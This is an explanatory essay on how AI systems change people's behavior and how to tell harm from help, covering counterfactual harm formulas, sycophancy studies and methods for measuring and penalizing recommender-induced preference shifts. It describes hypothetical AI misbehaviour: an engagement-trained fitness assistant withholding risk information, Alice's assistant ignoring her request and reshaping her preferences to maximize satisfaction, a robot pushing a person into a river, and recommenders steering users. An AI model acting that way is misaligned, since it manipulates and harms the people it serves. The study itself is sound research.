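# When AI Changes What People Do: Telling Harm from Help

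## What has to be decided when AI changes behavior

AI-induced behavior change is a difference an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes to what a person does. Most of these systems are ordinary consumer products. A recommender feed selects and orders videos or posts for each user, usually by predicted clicks and viewing time, and so affects what people watch and for how long. A fitness app affects how much they walk, and a tutoring program affects how they study. A chatbot may affect whom someone calls after a quarrel or where they put their savings. More than 200 million people a month ask generative AI for financial advice, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026).

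People seek out some of this influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that changing the user for the better may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Other changes leave people worse off, or only seem to, and there is no agreed way to tell the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation (roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgment) and how to separate it from legitimate influence.

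### Behavior, belief, preference and ability

Influence, in the broad sense, is any difference that a system makes to a person's behavior, beliefs, preferences or abilities. These four are easy to confuse. For example, a driver who starts using a navigation app might take a different road to work (behavior), think that this road is faster (belief), come to dislike motorways (preference) and, after two years, no longer be able to find her way across town unaided (ability). A log of her routes would show only the change in behavior.

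The changes also cause one another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. In its causal diagram, preference and behavior affect each other, because people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. Ability and behavior affect each other too, because practice builds skill and people avoid what they find hard. Ability also affects preference, since people on average prefer what comes easily to them. The surroundings in which a person chooses, including the layout of a screen, affect all three. If this is right, it weakens the common defense that practitioners of behavior-change techniques merely influence what people do and leave every option open, because a year of altered behavior may well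 change what people want.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of wants: immediate urges, practical goals, longer commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values. One can change without the others. A person may click on more celebrity gossip each month without valuing it any more than before, and software that infers preferences from clicks will detect the extra clicks but not that the person's values stayed the same.

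### When a change counts as AI-induced

A change is AI-induced if the system made a difference to it, and judging that requires a situation to compare with, called the baseline. For their baseline, Carroll and colleagues use the course a person's preferences would have taken had the system done nothing. A baseline can also be life with a different system, rather than life without AI.

Rahman and colleagues used such a baseline. They had 240 American investors rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to the person's demographics and values, while the recommendation and underlying evidence stayed the same. In that group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% in the other. The gap of 24 percentage points is the influence of the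 tailoring. The experiment doesn't measure the influence of talking to an AI compared with not talking to one, because every participant did. It also doesn't show whether anyone was worse off, because the researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible.

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Maya's evening scrolling rises from 30 to 90 minutes in a year with a recommender feed. Without the feed it would have risen to 50 minutes anyway, so the feed accounts for 40 of the 60 extra minutes. Her evening language practice, meanwhile, rises from 0 to 40 minutes with an AI tutor, and without the tutor it would have stayed at 0. Both systems have put her 40 minutes from where she would have been. Many people will feel that the two cases differ, and whatever the difference is, it cannot lie in the figure. (In real life nobody observes the 50 or the second 0. Researchers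 have to estimate them, typically from a group of similar people who did not use the system.)

AI can change people's behavior without anyone intending it. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) defines influence as one agent taking an action that causes a change in another, which is broad enough to include all human communication. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical fitness assistant whose training rewards engagement. It withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise and exploits users' worries about their bodies, and users injure themselves. A poorly chosen training objective is enough to cause this, even if the developers didn't want it to happen.

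Intention matters to blame. It separates murder from manslaughter, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold the human designers or deployers responsible for what an autonomous system does. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. But whether the change leaves the user better or worse off is a separate question, and we can investigate it without first deciding who is to blame.

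### Harms, wrongs and whose they are

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes suffering harm, which is being in a harmed state, from harming someone, which is bringing that state about. If Anne's nose is broken, she is in a harmed state even if it would have broken whatever anyone did. Likewise, a user who sleeps badly after months of late-night scrolling can be in a harmed state while people still argue over how far the feed's makers harmed her. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a harmed state, but the most prominent definition compares how the person fares with how she would otherwise have fared.

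Wronging someone means violating a claim that the person has, such as the claim to decide for herself. A surgeon who cuts a patient's skin to mend a broken leg does some harm, but doesn't wrong the patient if he has consented. A doctor who secretly injects a patient with a safe and effective vaccine wrongs the patient without harming him. Gabriel and colleagues discuss a person dying of thirst in the desert, to whom someone with plenty of water sells a drink at a high price. Both benefit, but the seller has taken unfair advantage of the buyer. Similarly, an assistant that tricked its user into a sensible pension plan would wrong her even though it made her richer.

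Lawmakers have sometimes required both manipulation and harm. Gabriel and colleagues quote the European Parliament's 2023 wording for Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. It prohibited purposefully manipulative techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The pension trick seems to fall outside that ban because it does no such harm.

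A change that harms someone may harm her in only one respect. In Unruh's example, a football player twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury is a harm, but the goal and the bonus pay may leave her better off overall. Most sizable changes caused by AI are mixed in this way. If a feed makes someone sleep less but also brings her friends, a finding about her sleep can't settle whether she is worse off overall until somebody weighs the friendships too.

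What benefits the user may also harm other people. An assistant that takes the user's side in every quarrel, for example, can please her but harm the people she quarrels with. Harm to others more clearly justifies public action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's harm principle, which holds that effectively preventing harm to people other than the actor is always a good reason for a criminal law. Harm to the user herself is the main worry about feeds, tutors and chatbots, and it is harder to judge because she chose to open the app and may well say that how she spends her evenings is her own business.

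### Why the user's satisfaction cannot settle the matter

Carroll and colleagues use the case of Alice to show what is wrong with the shortcut that answer suggests, which is asking users whether they are satisfied. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction during training than continually encouraging good habits. So the assistant ignores her original request, soothes her, and supports her as unhealthy eating becomes routine. By the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though the same outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

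We can write Alice's satisfaction as *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where *s* is her situation, including what she eats, and θ is the state of mind from which she judges it (her preferences, beliefs and emotions). An assistant can raise her satisfaction by improving *s* while θ stays fixed, which is what Alice asked for. It can also shift θ until she no longer minds *s*, even if *s* stays the same or gets worse. We can't tell which happened just from her being highly satisfied at the end.

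Alice was not necessarily harmed. If her fears were far out of proportion to any real danger and were making her miserable, an assistant that calmed her until she could enjoy a hamburger would look more like a good therapist. Carroll and colleagues make the general point with another of their examples, showing that one can retell the story so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics. To tell whether the assistant harmed or helped Alice, we need to know about her health, her reasons and how the assistant influenced her, none of which a satisfaction score contains.

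Experiments with real users support this worry. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more, even though talking to it made them less inclined toward prosocial behavior. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed users for three weeks. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Yet over the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Companies mostly ask whether users are satisfied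 with the product, but users can evidently be satisfied with it and still be less satisfied with their lives outside it.

An AI can also change people's decisions without detectably changing how they rate it. In the stock-ranking experiment, tailored arguments made no detectable difference to how participants judged the AI's quality, correctness, intelligence or trustworthiness. Participants did report feeling more influenced, but a developer who tracked only the usual ratings would have missed this.

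A user's satisfaction is still some evidence of whether the AI helped. A complaint is usually a reason to look further, and on some theories of welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person), feeling satisfied is part of living well. But dissatisfaction can also mislead, as when a student resents the drills that are teaching her to read Russian.

### Four criteria and two uses for them

Four criteria have better claims than satisfaction to tell harm from help.

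- Comparison with what would have happened otherwise: a change harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been under the baseline, and helps her if it leaves her better off.
- Endorsement on reflection: a change is acceptable if the person affected approves of it, given adequate information, enough time and freedom from pressure.
- Autonomy: a change is acceptable if she still governs her life by values and reasoning that are her own, and suspect if it came about by getting around her judgment.
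- Measures of welfare: a change helps if her life goes better for her, as judged by her health, her feelings, the satisfaction of her desires or whatever else a good life consists in.

These criteria overlap. The comparison needs a definition of "worse off", which a measure of welfare is supposed to supply. Autonomy is partly about whether someone has been wronged, since a trick that benefits someone may fail the autonomy criterion but pass the welfare one.

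People use such criteria either to judge a change afterwards or to set a system's objective beforehand, and a criterion can work well for one use and badly for the other. A researcher, a court or the user herself can judge a past change on whatever evidence is available, and may leave a borderline case undecided. A developer setting an objective has to turn the criterion into a quantity that training can raise, and training will then favor any behavior that raises it, including behavior that nobody had in mind. Alice's assistant shows what can happen when satisfaction becomes the objective. Her approval would be better evidence if the assistant had not helped produce it, and the same difficulty threatens any criterion that relies on the user's own verdict.

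Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system's best option was to do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a unifying theory of how to help someone whose wants are changing.

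## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to skip a scan that would have caught a tumor in time. The conversation harms him because he is worse off than he would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the comparison in terms of possible worlds. We compare the man's actual life with his life in the closest possible world where the conversation doesn't occur, roughly the one that differs from ours only as much as the conversation's absence requires.

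Feit (2023), in *Bad things*, defends the account at book length. But "had it not occurred" is vague, because a doctor who had not prescribed a drug might have prescribed nothing or a different drug. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, deal with this by naming a default action as the baseline. We would normally compare a medicine with a placebo to find out whether it is harmful, but we would compare a negligent doctor's actions with standard care to find out whether she harmed a patient.

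### A formula for harm and benefit

Suppose that someone takes action *a* and outcome *y* follows. Richens and colleagues define the harm and the benefit of the action, relative to the default action *ā*, as follows (for continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum):

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) = Σ<sub>*y*′</sub> P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

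*b*(*a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) = Σ<sub>*y*′</sub> P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) × max{0, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′)}

- *x* is the context, meaning everything relevant that the action can't influence, such as a patient's medical history.
- *y*′ is an outcome that the default action might have led to.
- *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good a situation is for her.
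- *M* is a causal model. It contains an equation for each variable, showing how its causes determine it, and probabilities for the chance factors.
- P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) is the probability that the default action would have led to *y*′, given what actually happened.
- max{0, …} replaces negative numbers with zero. The harm formula therefore counts only the cases where the default would have turned out better, and the benefit formula only those where it would have turned out worse.

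To estimate harm before acting, we average *h* over the outcomes that the action might have. This gives the expected harm, E[*h* | *a*, *x*], and the same step gives the expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[*U* | *a*, *x*] − E[*U* | *ā*, *x*] = E[*b* | *a*, *x*] − E[*h* | *a*, *x*].

The difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. To prove this, compare each possible outcome of the action with each possible outcome of the default. If the action's outcome has higher utility, the difference is a benefit, and if it has lower utility, the shortfall is a harm. Averaging over all such pairs gives the equation. So anyone who cares only about expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

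### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Utility is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who dies, and the default is no treatment. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it.

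Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Per 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

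Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but doctors prefer the one that kills nobody.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would have died. The expected harm would be 0.2 if every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, and 0 if none would have. No trial can determine which is true, because nobody is both treated and untreated.

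Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculates what we can learn from a trial about how many people an intervention harms. If a proportion *p*<sub>0</sub> of people do well without the intervention and *p*<sub>1</sub> do well with it, the proportion harmed is between max(0, *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) and min(*p*<sub>0</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>). For both treatments, this range is 0 to 0.2. So we can't tell the treatments apart by their recovery rates, and we prefer treatment 1 only because we know how it works.

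### What an average effect of zero leaves open

Kallus, who works at Netflix and Cornell, applies this idea to the experiments that online platforms run before changing a product (A/B tests). Suppose half of the users shown version A click, and half of those shown version B click. Switching from A to B may affect no one, or it may stop half of all users from clicking and cause the other half to start. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that a change is harmless.

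The same is true of outcomes that matter more than clicks. Suppose a trial finds that half of the people given a companion chatbot feel lonely, and so do half of those not given it. The proportion it makes lonely could be anything from 0 to 50%. Knowing more about the participants narrows the range. Suppose half of them live alone, and the chatbot lowers the rate of loneliness from 70% to 50% in that group but raises it from 30% to 50% among the rest. The average effect is still zero, but Kallus's bounds now put the proportion harmed between 10% and 40%.

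*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action that does better on average can still harm a large proportion of people if its effects vary enough from person to person.

### Training a system to avoid harm

A developer who wants a system to avoid harm, and not just to do well on average, can subtract a penalty for harm from its objective. Richens and colleagues use *U* − *λh*, where *λ* sets the extra weight on harm. They test this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and loses only 2% of the effect.

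Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages a stock investment. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and over much of the range of penalties it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant with a high enough penalty on harm makes the trade.

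Most objectives in machine learning, including clicks and user ratings, depend only on what the system did and what happened next. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every such objective has some change in circumstances after which maximizing it means choosing needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the new circumstances. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur in practice.

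The penalty works properly only if the default stays fixed. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a case of Erik Carlson's in which Batman faces four buttons. Button 1 would leave him very well off, button 2 slightly less so, button 3 very badly off, and button 4 even worse off. If he had not pressed button 2, he would have pressed button 1, and if he had not pressed button 3, he would have pressed button 4. On the simple account, pressing button 2 harms him and pressing button 3 does not. A system that minimized harm in this sense would choose button 3 over button 2, even though button 3 leaves him much worse off. If we compare every button with the same default, button 3 never counts as less harmful than button 2.

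Counting how many people an option harms can also mislead. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. This can happen because a head count ignores how much each person gains or loses. Similarly, a company that tested each version of its feed only against the previous one could end up with a version that leaves most users worse off than the original did.

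Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can't produce a circle. But treatments 1 and 2 have the same average utility, so this method loses the distinction between them that made the harm formula attractive. The formula with one fixed default also avoids the circle, because it accounts for the size of each loss and gives every option a single score. Both methods depend heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing how far apart the outcomes are in value, without changing their order, can produce any ranking of the three tuberculosis options.

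### Golf clubs, a cannonball and a crash

Philosophers have mostly argued about cases where the simple account implies a conclusion few people accept. In one, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple account Batman harmed him, although it seems more natural to say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. We could also ask whether a chatbot harms a tenant, or merely fails to benefit her, when it answers her question about her rent without mentioning a housing benefit she could claim.

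Another problem is preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. If Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body, the simple account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Technology companies could use the same reasoning to deny that their products cause harm. If a feed keeps someone awake until 2 a.m., its makers can point out that a rival's app would have kept her up just as late, and the rival can say the same about the feed.

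An act that looks harmful sometimes prevents something worse. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that detects a stationary car in its path. It will hit the stationary car within 8 seconds, but Bob, the driver of the autonomous car, would need up to 10 seconds to take control. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less than the collision would have. On the simple account, the car did not harm Bob if the alternative is doing nothing, but Bob thinks it did.

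Beckers and colleagues answer these problems with a definition that adds to the comparison a default utility and a more refined notion of cause, called actual causation. The default utility is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. To test for actual causation, we ask whether the outcome would still have occurred without the event, holding some other facts as they actually were. An event harms a person if it leaves her below the default utility and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not have left her even worse off.

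Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is that he doesn't get them, and Batman's decision did no harm. If Batman had bought his loyal caddy Robin a set every season, the default would be that Robin gets the clubs, and the same decision would harm him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

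In the heart attack case, we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. By the same reasoning, the feed harmed the woman it kept awake, whatever the rival would have done.

If the car's only choices were the fence and the collision, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, it strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

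Richens and colleagues handle the same cases differently. They choose a suitable default action for the golf clubs, and for preemption they measure only the *direct* harm, leaving out any effect the action has by changing what others do. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has given a principled rule for which effects to leave out. They also object to default actions. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction, the obvious default is what the doctor actually did, so comparing the action with the default would show no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that here we should compare with no treatment.

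The definition of harm proposed by Beckers and colleagues also faces a counterexample. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer swims out, one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if the officer stays, a second sharpshooter will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. Under the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired. In fact, the officer could not have saved him.

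Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action, and Beckers and colleagues define it relative to a default utility. Both leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition, so neither definition works without human judgment.

### Giving up harm, or giving up the comparison

Cases like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley to argue in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace the notion with better-behaved ones. In the passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he observes that the comparative account faces counterexamples that seem fatal and that no rival has caught on. Applying his proposal to a feed would mean reporting that users sleep twenty minutes less and see their friends more often, without asking whether the feed harmed them.

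Johansson and Risberg reply that the concept of harm is sounder than Bradley thinks. They propose that to harm someone is simply to affect her well-being adversely. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if some other event would have done equal damage, and a heart attack can likewise harm a man whom a cannonball was about to kill. Where it is unclear whether an act harmed someone, as with the golf clubs, it is just as unclear whether the act adversely affected her well-being, as we should expect if the two are the same thing. This is a reasonable defense of the concept, but it gives little help to a court or a developer who needs to decide an unclear case.

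Alastair Norcross takes a position between these two. He holds that whether it is true to say an act harmed someone depends on the context in which we say it, because the context determines which alternative we compare the act with. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* defends this view against critics, while *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against it. Johansson and Risberg object that an act is either wrong or not, whatever the context, so harm could hardly matter to ethics if it varied with context. Still, Norcross's view fits what experiments can measure, since a trial compares one specified version of a product with another.

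Other philosophers keep the concept of harm but drop the comparison. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing a person pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death harms them. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin counts a condition as a harm if it is sufficiently at odds with the person's will. Neither view requires working out how well off the person would otherwise have been. Shiffrin's best-known kind of case is a rescue that injures the person rescued. In one example, Veronica pulls Betty from a river and accidentally breaks her arm. Betty is far better off than if she had drowned, but a broken arm is a bad state to be in, and Veronica caused it.

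Richens and colleagues raise two objections. First, someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize seems to harm her, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. Second, to establish that Veronica *caused* the broken arm, we normally have to ask what would have happened if she had acted differently, so we still need the comparison. Even so, Harman's and Shiffrin's views explain why a user can complain that an app made her ill even if she is better off overall.

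Comparing a person with how she was before, instead of with how she would have been, can miss harm. Johansson and Risberg give the example of a boy who is recovering from a long illness. His mother secretly gives him a drug that makes some symptoms permanent, and he ends up exactly as well off as he was before she did it. She has harmed him, because he would have recovered. Similarly, a school that compares its students' scores only before and after they start using an AI tutor could miss that the tutor held them back.

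### What the account needs to judge Maya's case

Maya scrolls for 90 minutes an evening with her feed and would have scrolled for 50 without it. Whether the feed harms her depends on what we compare her evenings with and how we measure how well off she is. Suppose she loses one minute of sleep for every four minutes she scrolls, and we measure only sleep. Compared with having no feed, she loses 10 minutes of sleep a night, so the feed harms her. But if she would otherwise have used a rival feed for 110 minutes, she gains 5 minutes, so on the simple account her feed benefits her. If we measure her friendships instead, and the feed keeps her in touch with cousins she would otherwise have lost contact with, it benefits her even compared with having no feed.

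Similarly, the language learner's 40 minutes of practice with the tutor look like a benefit if she would otherwise have done little with the time, but they may not be one if she would have joined an evening class and made friends there.

Many philosophers like the counterfactual account because it seems neutral about what well-being is. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that it is not, and that it handles omission and preemption poorly because it leaves out the assumptions about well-being that we make when we judge harm. In Maya's case, at least, applying the account requires first deciding how much sleep and cousins matter.

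The formula also uses a single utility function to rate both the life Maya has and the life she would have had. If the feed has changed what she wants from an evening, as the assistant changed how Alice felt about her diet, the formula gives no rule for choosing between her present ratings and the ones she would have had without the feed.

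## Measuring how far a system moves people from their own course

When a feed may have changed what Maya wants, we can measure how far her preferences or behavior are from what they would have been without it, before deciding whether it harmed her. This distance is her counterfactual divergence. A large divergence may be a warning sign worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that she is worse off.

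In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that a company could run before releasing a new recommender. They were mainly worried about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A recommender rewarded for long-run engagement has an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because the platform has more videos to suit them.

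### Simulating the same users twice

The procedure starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate what a user currently likes. A fixed formula converts the estimate into a probability of choosing each item on the next screen, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit users' actual choices. The formula is based on the assumption that the more a user likes an item, the more often she picks it, with some randomness.

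The network can then simulate a user. It estimates her preferences from her history, the new recommender selects a screen of items, and the network simulates her choice. The researchers add that choice to her history and repeat these steps. This forecasts how her preferences would change under a recommender that no real person has used yet.

They then simulate the same user with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the changes in her preferences *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, they would measure how her preferences would change if she could take in all available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so they approximate it with random selection, where at least no algorithm is steering what she sees.

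### The distance formula

The gap between the two simulations is

*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *n*<sub>*t*</sub>]

- *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the item the user chooses at step *t* under the new recommender, written as a list of numbers that describe its features.
- *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is her preferences at that step under the new recommender, with one number for how much she likes each feature.
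- *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is her preferences at the same step under the random recommender.
- The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives her engagement with the item.
- E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the steps.

We measure how much more she liked everything she chose with the new recommender than she would have liked it with her natural preferences.

Suppose videos have only two features, gossip and cooking. After a month with a new feed, Maya's liking for gossip is 0.9 and her liking for cooking is 0.2. If the feed had shown her random videos instead, they would have been 0.3 and 0.6. Each pure gossip video she picks adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the distance, so ten of them add 6.

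The formula detects tastes that Maya has gained and acts on, but it can miss tastes that she has lost. In this example, she likes cooking much less than she would have, which adds nothing to *D* because she chose no cooking videos. *D* can also be negative, if she would have liked her choices even more with her natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures of distance could easily replace this one.

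### Training a recommender to stay close

To discourage divergence, a developer can subtract some multiple *λ* of the distance from engagement. At each step this gives

*x* · *u* − *λ*(*x* · *u* − *x* · *n*) = (1 − *λ*)(*x* · *u*) + *λ*(*x* · *n*).

So penalizing distance amounts to judging each item partly by the preferences the user would have had anyway. The 2022 paper adds a third standard, the preferences she started with. The researchers call this baseline very crude, because people's preferences change even without a recommender, but they include it as a hedge. In their experiments, the recommender maximizes the unweighted sum of the scores under the three standards.

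The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to serve well. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, trained the network on 7,500 of them and tested it on the rest. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

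The table shows average totals over 1,000 trajectories for three recommenders. The short-sighted one maximizes only immediate engagement. Subtracting the third row from the first gives the distance *D* in the last row. (Because of rounding, some of the published sums differ slightly from the sum of their rows.)

| Engagement, judged by | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Penalized reinforcement learning |
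|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |
| Distance from her natural course | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning gathered the users in one region of the circle. They liked what they saw there, but would have disliked it with their natural preferences. The penalty kept users close to their natural course and reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, although a company that sells advertising might consider it significant.

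For these results, the recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When they were trained on the network instead, the penalized recommender still scored far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true score.

The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the same sum it was scored on. That sum is defined so that distance lowers it, so the high score of 16.05 shows that training can reduce distance, but not that users would be better off. The researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would benefit from shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Real people also change what they want because they learn about the world, whereas the simulated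 users only learned what kind of content to expect.

### Removing the incentive to change people

A penalty on distance from the baseline discourages every departure, including accidental ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a narrower method, which removes the system's incentive to change people. Designers first decide which parts of the world are *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what we want for them and easy to damage them by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. Changing the delicate part can't raise this score, so the system gains nothing by doing it.

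In the paper's illustration, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary reward-maximizing robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the robot did, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

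For a recommender, the delicate part would be the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how these would have developed. Designers can simulate a default recommender that they trust, apply a rule about how preferences usually change, or freeze preferences at their present values. In a simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles, all three methods slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy.

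Preferences still drifted. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw more of, so even a random recommender changed their preferences. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Suppose the articles that most interest a certain reader would also radicalize him. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize him would still do so by picking interesting articles. A penalty on distance could detect this because it measures the effect, regardless of the incentive.

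The drift under random recommendations also matters for natural preference shifts. If people come to like what they see, a random feed influences them too, so the "natural" course is partly caused by the feed.

### Any departure from doing nothing

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence without choosing a measure of distance. They compare how a person's reward function (the *R*<sub>θ</sub> of Alice's case) develops with the system and under an *inaction policy*, in which the AI does nothing at every step. A system with policy π influences the person if

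P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>*H*−1</sub> | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>*H*−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>),

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> is her state of mind at step *t*, *H* is the number of steps and π<sub>noop</sub> is the inaction policy. So the system influences her if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would have been had the system done nothing.

This definition has no threshold, so a weather app that makes someone want an umbrella influences her, and so does a therapy chatbot that cures a phobia. Banning all such influence would be far too cautious, and in most of the researchers' examples it would leave the system doing nothing.

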